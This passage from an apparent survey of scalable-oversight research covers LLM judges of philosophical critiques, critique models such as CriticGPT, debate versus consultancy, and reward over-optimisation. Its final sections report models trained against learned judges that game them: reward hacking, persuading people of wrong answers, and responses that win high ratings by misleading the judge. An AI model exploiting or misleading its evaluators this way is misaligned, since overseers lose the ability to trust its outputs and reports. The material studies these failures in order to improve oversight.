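One possible explanation is that the untrained model overrated fluent, confident prose. Another is how the researchers built LMCA. They had models write many critiques, then selected some that the best model judges disagreed about or rated highly, including some rated highly by mistake. The bad model-written critiques in LMCA are therefore partly a selection of texts that models overrate.

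The researchers rewrote the critiques to test whether the model had only learned to recognise a style. The trained model kept its advantage on the rewritten versions. Even before training, rewriting hardly changed the ratings, so the wording is less likely to have been the original problem. But rewriting can preserve a critique's length, the type of point it makes, and anything else that distinguishes the authors' critiques from a model's.

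Authorship is a good clue to quality in LMCA. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that the long critiques they wrote themselves were almost always strong, while model-written ones were disproportionately weak. Suppose a position has one human critique that deserves 0.9 and two model-written ones that deserve 0.1. A judge could get a ranking error of zero by recognising only who wrote each critique. Comparing only critiques by the same type of author would remove this clue and be a more demanding test than rewriting.

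### A judge that accepts too many counterexamples

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, studied a more specific kind of argument. Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case it gets wrong, then repair the definition and try again. Drucker and Mahowald had models do this for 20 concepts, starting from simple definitions such as "a game is an activity done for fun". One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated.

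They then took 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written in early rounds. They rated these themselves, as did three philosophy graduate students. The five raters judged 32% valid on average, but Opus 4.5 judged 60% valid. Comparing each rater with the model on each item gives 300 pairs of verdicts:

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 accepts | 84 | 96 |
| Opus 4.5 rejects | 12 | 108 |

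Drucker and Mahowald report the figures 96 and 12, and the other two follow from the acceptance rates. If we treat the human judgments as correct, the model accepted 88% of valid counterexamples and 47% of invalid ones.

Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for agreement, doesn't show how one-sided these errors are. It corrects for chance in the same way as the similarity formula of Goel and colleagues. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people, and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus 4.5 and each person. By this measure, the model was as good a rater as any of the people, although it was far more lenient than their average.

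All five people and Opus 4.5 accepted the example of a stressed professional poker player, who is playing a game but not having fun. Another proposed counterexample, to the requirement that neighbours live close together, was a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. They all rejected it, since two miles can be close in the country. But Opus 4.5 accepted children's make-believe without fixed rules as an example of a game, and four of the five people didn't. Its justification was that developmental psychologists and game theorists call it a game. Under the LMCA rubric, such an appeal to authority would earn no credit.

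People agreed with each other much less here than we would expect from kappa values in a well-defined task. One reason may be that a verdict on a counterexample often depends on a small conceptual question, such as whether make-believe is a game. LMCA raters can sometimes give a critique partial credit without answering the question behind it. They also had a much longer rubric and discussed many of their disagreements.

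### How well models write arguments

The index scores only judging, so it can't show whether models judge conceptual arguments better than they write them. Cooper and colleagues have proposed a way to measure writing on the same scale. A model writes a new critique of a position that already has three rated critiques. A second model receives the rubric and those three critiques with their ratings, then rates the new one. They say this gives fairly accurate ratings, but they haven't yet added a writing score to the index.

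The examples in the prompt may make the second model stricter. Without a correction like this, a judge that overrates models' bad critiques would make models look like better writers than they are. Human raters can make a similar mistake. Cooper and colleagues noticed that models sometimes seem to make a good point by accident and then show in the next sentence that they didn't understand it. An expert who knows the good version of the argument can easily read it into a vague sentence.

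In *The Counterexample Game*, less than a third of Opus 4.5's counterexamples were valid by the human raters' standard. By its own lenient standard, the valid share fell from 69% of its first counterexamples to 17–30% from the sixth round on. Some decline is expected, because the instructions always asked for a counterexample and a better definition has fewer. But in longer games played by three different models, the definitions stopped becoming more accurate after about two rounds, according to Opus 4.5, while growing from 11 words to 95, mostly because the models added clauses to deal with special cases.

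Opus 4.5 could still have improved its own work by keeping only the counterexamples it accepted. The average rater also accepted 84 of those 180, or 47%, compared with 32% of all the counterexamples, a gain of about 15 points. More than half of those kept would still have been invalid by the raters' verdicts.

### Whose judgement the ratings measure

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in LMCA. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 critiques have more than one, and more than half depend on a single person's judgement. Her ratings are careful but contain some noise. On the 52 critiques that several people rated, her first ratings were 0.123 away from the group's final average. After she rechecked most of them, but before any discussion, the distance fell to 0.077.

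She also rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest model judges. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it misses the ones the models share, and the models get credit for agreeing with her on those. On the 52 critiques, she felt that seeing the models' verdicts added little to the benefit of checking again.

The rating software hid the source of each critique, but the raters could also usually tell from the style whether a model had written it. If an expert is quicker to dismiss prose that sounds like a chatbot's, a model trained on the ratings will learn to do the same.

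Experts' standards can also shift as they get used to AI. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a study that followed 16 philosophers for three years as they assessed anonymised philosophical texts. As they came to recognise AI's formal competence, they became stricter about what they counted as genuine philosophical thinking. They may have been learning where AI's real weaknesses are, or defending their own field against AI. Either way, ratings from different years wouldn't be quite comparable.

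Asking more people doesn't solve the problem if nobody checks whether they agree. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, compared 12 open models with online workers who had made nearly 14,000 choices between pairs of arguments. The best model's agreement with the workers reached a kappa of 0.49, and its choices produced rankings that correlated only moderately with theirs. But only one worker judged each pair, so we can't tell whether 0.49 is poor or close to the best anyone could do. LMCA has far fewer ratings, but its raters judged enough of the same items to estimate the highest agreement a model could reach.

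That ceiling applies to people who worked on the project together and discussed their disagreements at length. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. The fine-tuned judge has the same limitation, because its training and test ratings both come mainly from Cooper. Some of its improvement on unseen critiques could come from learning her habits, such as how much credit she gives to a good point that the critic never develops. A first check with the existing data would be to see whether training moved the model's ratings towards hers alone on critiques where she and another rater clearly disagreed.

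## Experiments in which critiques and debates help a weaker judge

The experts who rated arguments for LMCA mostly worked without help. Most plans for scalable oversight would help the judge, usually with a critique written by a model or a debate between two models. This can only work if judges recognise a good objection when given one. Researchers have been testing this since before ChatGPT, nearly always on questions with known answers.

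### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had models summarise one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting. They fine-tuned a model to imitate critiques that people had written of such summaries. Then they asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could find. In one condition people worked alone, and in the other they also saw eight critiques by the model and could adopt any of them with a click. With this help they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. For summaries written by the model itself, the share in which people found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%.

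To check whether people were simply accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers had some writers produce misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that the writer described. People working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, and people with the model's critiques found it 45% of the time. The writers also judged whether the critiques were valid, and accepted 73% of those written without help and 71% of those written with it, so the extra critiques were about as good as the others. Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws, in a task that takes about ten minutes at most.

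Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain every flaw it can detect. They scored generation, discrimination and critiquing by the quality of the answers each leads to. The model writes two answers to a question. The generation score is the average quality of the two, and the discrimination score is the quality of the one the model rates as less likely to be flawed. For the critiquing score, the model criticises both answers, a person decides which critiques are valid and how serious the flaws are, and the score is the quality of the answer with the less serious flaw.

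Suppose half of a model's answers are flawless. Choosing at random between two answers then gives a flawless one 50% of the time. The choice matters only when one answer is flawless and the other is flawed, which is true of half of all pairs. In another quarter, both are flawless. If the model's yes-or-no verdicts pick the flawless answer in 80% of the mixed pairs, the overall result is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65%. If the model can name a valid flaw in only 40% of flawed answers, its critiques identify the flawed answer in 40% of the mixed pairs, and a coin toss decides the rest. This picks the flawless answer in 70% of the mixed pairs and 60% of the time overall. The 5-point difference comes from flaws that the model can detect but can't explain.

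On summaries, discrimination beat critiquing even though critiquing had the advantage of a person throwing out the bad critiques, and the gap didn't shrink as models grew. However, a model might reject an answer because its style resembles that of a careless writer in the training data, without having noticed any particular flaw. Results on four artificial tasks were split, with discrimination ahead on logic puzzles and critiquing ahead on addition and reading comprehension.

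### Critiques of code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried the same idea on harder material. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. People struggle to tell whether a critique has missed something, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs they had inserted. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning.

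One published example is a function that should only open files inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT objected that files in a directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. A programmer can confirm this flaw in seconds but could easily overlook it.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years of experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

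CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also invented more, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who edited a draft by CriticGPT wrote critiques about as thorough as its own. Their critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone.

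The paper's best-known result concerns answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless. Most of them didn't involve code. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a second person reviewed both the answer and the critique, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person did so in only 6% of cases. This comparison favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to. A critic that flagged suspicious answers without giving any reason would also have raised the figure. In the other 76% of cases, the objection the reviewer checked turned out to be wrong or minor.

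### Help that leaves people worse than the model

A simpler kind of help is to let people question the model. Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered hard questions better than either they or the model did alone. But *Confirmation bias* reanalysed their data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well overall by answering what they knew and copying the model on the rest, a strategy that stops helping once the model knows everything they know.

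The paper's first experiment therefore used topics that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told 192 people that the model was usually right, and chose each person's four questions so that the model was right on three of them. People answered 55% of the questions correctly before chatting with the model and 71% afterward. They would have got 75% by always copying the model.

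Half of the judges first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, which wasn't a significant difference overall. But they did better on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones an overseer should worry about most.

People gave the right answer in 72 of the cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people had caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies. So questioning a model can expose its mistakes, though not often enough here to make up for the times people wrongly overruled it.

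In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online, and some also had GPT-4's advice on how to check its claims. The advice had no overall benefit. With or without it, people became more confident in the answers, including wrong ones, after researching them.

### Consultancy as a baseline

Debate experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In *assigned* consultancy, researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. In *open* consultancy, the consultant defends its own answer to the question.

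The choice between assigned and open consultancy makes a large difference to the baseline. A judge who always believes the consultant is right 50% of the time in assigned consultancy, but as often as the consultant in open consultancy. Suppose instead that the judge accepts 90% of arguments for right answers and 60% of arguments for wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is (90 + 40) / 2 = 65% in assigned consultancy, and 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 40 = 77.5% in open consultancy with a consultant that is right 75% of the time. The same judge scores 12.5 points lower in assigned consultancy, which gives debate more room to look better by comparison.

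Assigned consultancy is still useful for measuring how easily a single persuasive model can mislead people. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 tricky questions about physics, probability and similar topics, then discuss five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied 67% of the time on a chatbot that had always been right and 21% of the time on one that had always been wrong. When they weren't told the right answers, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right.

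Arguing for the truth gave the chatbot an advantage only when people were already very confident in their answer. This is probably partly because Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard. Students who answered them without help were right only 47% of the time, so many true answers must have seemed less plausible than the false ones. But true answers can also seem less plausible on the questions where people most need help, and on conceptual questions nobody can tell them afterwards which advice was right.

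### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the result that did most to make debate look practical. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, the two answers and three rounds of argument, but not the story. In the consultancy condition, a single model argued for an answer it had been assigned.

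| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive without training them, by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is some evidence for Irving, Christiano and Amodei's central claim that in a debate it's harder to lie than to refute a lie.

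The hidden story explains much of the success. Debaters could quote it, and software marked every quotation that matched the text, so the judge knew which ones to trust. An honest debater could therefore give the judge decisive evidence that the judge lacked and needed no skill to verify. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, the dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right. When human judges reached the wrong verdict, the honest debater had most often argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. So the experiment mainly tests whether debaters can find the right passage, and hardly tests whether judges can follow reasoning that is too difficult for them.

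*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image understanding, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all of them. The paper also compared debate with a tougher baseline, in which the judge answers without help. According to the summary by Carro and colleagues, debate offered little benefit over this baseline when no text was hidden from the judge, and sometimes reduced accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Part of debate's lead over consultancy must therefore have come from assigned consultants misleading the judge.

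### Five pairs of models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, which is the same model in another role, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is right. The experiment hides nothing from the judge and doesn't make any model defend an answer it considers wrong. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same procedure without the critic.

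The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right solutions and for recognising wrong ones. If 74% of solutions were right, a judge that approved everything would be 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 43%.

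| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Gain from one critique | Judge checks: consultancy | Judge checks: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 82% | 31% |
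| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 67% | 53% |

Gains are in points of macro-F1. The first gain compares debate with consultancy, and the second compares a solution plus the critic's opening statement with the solution alone. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked something for itself, based on a review of the transcripts. Debate helped the first three pairs. For the other two, any gain was smaller than the roughly 3 to 5 points the experiment could detect.

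Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separate the pairs. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the solution. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better. Second, the judge must check the critic's objection rather than just summarise it. The gpt-oss judge usually checked solutions when only the proposer took part, but mostly stopped checking when there was also a critic.

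Both conditions held for three pairs and both failed for two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. The researchers call the first condition a hypothesis. A further test, in which they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the same model as the debaters, gives it some support. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge had less room to improve. Its macro-F1 was 81% with consultancy, compared with 69% for the weaker judge, and both reached about 83% or 84% with debate.

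The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. The Qwen3.5-35B judge sometimes responded by inventing a counterexample, often with an arithmetic error, and rejecting a correct solution that both debaters had endorsed. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. The researchers consider this the more reliable figure for that pair.

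Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. For the pairs that benefited, adding the later speeches changed the verdict in at most 6% of cases. In the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant that had its own solution made no significant difference to one judge and made another worse, so independent objections seem to help judges in a way that more advocacy doesn't.

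The effect of a critique on *false acceptance*, the approval of wrong solutions, depended on how the judge already tended to rule. One critique lowered the Qwen3.5-35B judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 35 percentage points and slightly raised its rate for correct ones. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many correct solutions. The critique raised its approval rate for those by 33 points, but also raised its rate for wrong solutions by 8.5 points.

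All five debater models were more accurate at judging solutions (76–91%) than at finding them (60–74%), though the two accuracies aren't directly comparable. The gap between them didn't predict where debate would help, which depended instead on how the critic compared with the judge.

In the pairs where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so simply adopting the critic's verdicts would have worked about as well. The judge is only useful if the critic might be dishonest, and the experiment gave the critic no reason to be. When the critic was wrong, it had usually endorsed a wrong solution, and it rarely invented objections to correct ones. CriticGPT had the opposite fault, perhaps partly because the search procedure in its standard version forced it to choose passages to criticise, whereas this critic was free to agree with the proposer.

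### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on 507 people, using questions about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question paired the true statement that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market with the false statement that it was limited to exploratory research. People chose a statement, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

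People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. In assigned consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while people became more confident. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate, unlike consultancy, helps people.

The gain from debate is probably real but smaller than it looks. The percentages correspond to 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. By chance, this group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so even guessing again would have raised its accuracy. Two other groups read debates before discussing them. Across all three groups, about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is clearly better than guessing but still far below the 88% that people reached with verified quotations. Only about 80 people took part in consultancy, so the size of debate's advantage over it is uncertain.

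People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern, with 94% accuracy among fairly confident verdicts. An overseer could use a judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to rely on and which to send to someone else, provided that confidence still predicts accuracy when a model is trying to mislead.

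The results for models as judges were mixed. Without special instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a false belief about the topic. In this condition, debates raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. These last results are hard to interpret because the models were instructed both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if they read strong arguments.

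### Groups of judges

Voudouris and others had proposed diverse juries as a defence against judges whose errors a debater can exploit, and Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. Among people, voting worked best. Group votes that combined individual answers were right 43% of the time before the debates and 63% after them. Weighting each vote by confidence raised accuracy after the debates to 65%. Discussion didn't help, since people were right 63% of the time before talking to each other and 62% afterwards. Talking to two models instead of other people made no significant difference either.

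Researchers gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief and others a false one, and had them discuss in juries of three. Copies in the minority gave in more often when they were right (26% of the time) than when they were wrong (18%). Requiring the jury to agree reduced its accuracy from 49% to 44%, and increasing its size from three to seven didn't help.

When the researchers instead drew the seven judges at random from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, and judges in the minority gave in more often when they were wrong than when they were right. This fits the earlier evidence that related models share mistakes. However, the researchers also gave these judges demographic profiles to adopt, so the benefit may come from either the mix of models or the profiles.

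### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement makes sense if a debate helps when it gives the judge something that the judge lacks and can check.

| Experiment | What the judge lacked | What the judge could check | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The story | Verified quotations | Large gains |
| Elasky and colleagues, three pairs | A reliable view of the solution | Examples and counterexamples | Gains of 7 to 16 points |
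| Elasky and colleagues, two pairs | Little that the critic could supply | The same, but judges often didn't | No detectable gain |
| Carro and colleagues, people | Facts about the topic | Very little | Modest gain |
| Carro and colleagues, models | Often nothing | Their own knowledge | Mixed |

Carro and colleagues give a similar explanation for their model judges. The relevant facts were probably already in the models' training data, so a debate could give them little new information and might lead them to abandon a right answer. People had more to learn but couldn't confirm it during the experiment, so they had to decide which side sounded more plausible. That may be why they gained less than the people who could rely on quotations.

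Some judges, such as Gemma-3-4B and the gpt-oss judge, are too weak to use the help. This is a difficulty for this account, which implies that the weakest judges should gain the most because they lack the most. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. If that's right, better debaters won't always make debate more useful, and a judge that benefits from it this year may be too weak for next year's models. People are hard to rank this way, because a person may know less than a small model and still be better at noticing an evasive reply.

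### What a short debate can't settle

Every question in these debate experiments has a right answer, and the judge usually knows that one of two options is correct. A debater then only has to make one option look worse than the other. But someone judging an objection to utilitarianism has to decide how much it should lower their confidence in the theory, and both sides may have misunderstood the question.

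The debates were also too short to contain obfuscated arguments, the kind that worry theorists most. Such an argument might hide its flaw among a hundred plausible steps, which would not fit in three turns of 100 words. Debate worked best on questions that a single quotation or counterexample could settle. It could well work on those questions and still fail on a long safety argument with no single decisive flaw.

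Checking is sometimes possible in philosophy. For example, any careful reader can confirm that the "ought" in the argument about Aunt Dahlia appears only in a report of what she believes. But people often disagreed about whether a proposed counterexample to a definition worked, even after seeing it. A critic can show the judge such a counterexample, but has nothing like a verified quotation to prove that it works.

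Experts also differ from the people in these experiments, who mostly knew little about the questions and had little reason to defend an answer. A philosopher who has argued for a position for years may be harder to mislead, or harder to correct. Khan and colleagues note another limitation: their debaters had been trained to be honest. Debaters that had learned from a judge's verdicts how to mislead that judge might behave quite differently.

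The deepest problem is measuring success. If a debate changes experts' minds about a conceptual question, we can't look up whether they are now right. Agreement among the experts wouldn't settle it either, as the discussions between the LMCA raters illustrate. A partial test would be to show new raters some critiques from LMCA, each with a model's honest reply, a deliberately misleading reply or no reply. We would then compare their ratings with the average from experts who had rated the critiques separately. If honest replies brought the new raters closer to that average and misleading ones didn't push them away from it, that would be some evidence that debate helps with conceptual questions too. If both kinds of reply moved them equally far, the test would only show that the model is persuasive.

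## What happens when a model is trained against a learned judge

In most of those experiments, the debaters were not trained to win a particular judge's approval. Training a model against a judge trains it to win that approval, and its outputs soon stop resembling ordinary ones. A judge that is accurate on ordinary outputs can therefore fail when a model is trained against it.

### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

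Suppose that one in every 1,000 outputs is flawed but gets the judge's top score. Someone who draws a single output has a 0.1% chance of meeting this mistake, so the judge would look nearly perfect in a normal test. A developer who draws 1,000 outputs and keeps the best by score has a

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of having at least one such output in the pool. How much this matters depends on how many sound outputs also get the top score. If one output in 100 does so deservedly, only 9% of the top scorers are flawed. On a harder task, where one in 10,000 does so deservedly, 91% of them are. The judge makes the same mistake equally often in both cases, but it does far more damage on the task where good outputs are rare.

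Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes how often the model writes the flawed output. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, weighted by β, the optimal solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the flawed output scores 1, all others score 0 and β is 0.1, the flawed output's multiplier is about 22,000, and its probability rises from 0.1% to 96%.

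Ways of pleasing a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than real skills do. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and compared their rewards on the training problems with those on new ones. The difference was much larger when the reward came from an answer key than when it came from a judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific, but they say they don't fully understand the result.

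### Scores that rise while quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first careful measurement of this problem. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for human raters. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models. The smaller models' scores went up, but the large model's score rose at first and later fell. This is over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking.

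For best-of-N sampling, the large model's score followed a simple formula:

R = d(α − γd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the outputs have drifted from those of the starting model, and α and γ are constants that depend on the judge. The score peaks at d = α/2γ, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the second d, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

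Quality usually falls only if the judge is systematically wrong about outputs unlike those it learned from. For example, a judge that has mostly seen good long answers and bad short ones may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors can't easily explain the fall. If the judge's score is quality plus noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, so quality still rises.

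More training data for the judge helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model of training, M comparisons can't raise average quality by more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among the possible responses, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises this limit by less than 40%. In their experiments, the square root of log M explained at least 97% of the variation in quality. The proof assumes that the quality of one response reveals nothing about another's, so the limit needn't apply to a judge that already knows the subject, such as the one fine-tuned on expert ratings of arguments.

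Human judges can also be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training hardly changed the models' accuracy.

| Task and source of the reward | Approval by people | Wrong verdicts | False acceptance |
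|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

After the first kind of training, people's judgements were less accurate than chance. These people had taken no part in the training, so what the models had learned from an automatic substitute for human judgement also misled people. With more time, they might have caught more of the errors. But a detection method that had spotted deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did no better than chance on these errors.

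### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls, developers could stop training at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for drifting had much the same effect as stopping early. It ended the improvement sooner, but it didn't make the outputs any better for a given amount of drift.

The peak is hard to find without knowing the true quality. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied when it occurs by planting known biases in a judge. The judge gave a bonus for a feature unrelated to the task, such as a certain word, layout or tone. The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged. This happened between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight runs, and never happened in the other two.

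How early the model learned to collect the bonus for a feature depended on whether that feature tended to appear in good answers. If it did, training reinforced the feature along with the skill, so this happened sooner. This makes early stopping harder, because there may be least time to stop training when the judge's bias looks most like good judgement.

Training for too long can leave a model worse than not training it at all. On a set of medical questions, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Some of the affected models still did about as well as before on a popular general benchmark judged by another language model, so a developer who watched only that benchmark could have missed the damage.

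### Stronger judges and larger panels

A more capable judge should be harder to exploit, and a panel of different judges harder still. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on GSM8K word problems. A small Qwen3 model answered the problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without its usual written reasoning. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

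Zhou then showed the answers to other judges. In the last two columns, a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 100.

| Judge | False acceptance before | After | Score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself (4B) | 65% | 91% | 31 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 27 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 21 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 38 | 17 |
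| Panel of the first three, all must accept | 44% | 55% | 31 | 9 |

Training had made the wrong answers more convincing to judges the model had never encountered. The panel helped less than it would have if its members' mistakes had been unrelated. Nine judges were worth only two independent votes for much the same reason. These results came from unfavorable conditions, though. Approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, and when Zhou let the model reason normally, it was right 84% of the time and the excess was only about 9 percentage points.

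Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging worked much better than using a stronger judge. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own first. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong.

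This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem, so it does little for people supervising a model that solves problems they can't. It also doesn't address bad reasoning that ends in a right answer, as in the VAIR solutions. On a conceptual question, the judge would have only its own opinion for comparison, and it might simply reject arguments for the other side.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. A large reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated responses to everyday requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models to reproduce its ratings, then used each of them to train other models. Agreement in the table is corrected for chance and has a maximum of 100.

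| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | What happened to the reference judge's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell in the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell in the end |
| 8B, taught to reason by rewards alone | 86.0 | Fell in the end |
| 4B, taught the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, taught the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

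The third and fourth judges agreed with the reference judge almost equally often, but training against them had opposite results. Plesner and colleagues had also found agreement to be a poor guide to the results of training.

The outputs behind the last two rows are worse than the results suggest. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 responses from a model trained with the 4B judge and found that it consistently got high ratings by misleading the judge instead of helping the user. The reference judge still approved these responses after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. GPT-4.1 approved them too. On the creative writing part of a popular benchmark, it preferred this 8-billion-parameter model's responses to the comparison model's about 90% of the time, which put the model above Gemini 2.5.

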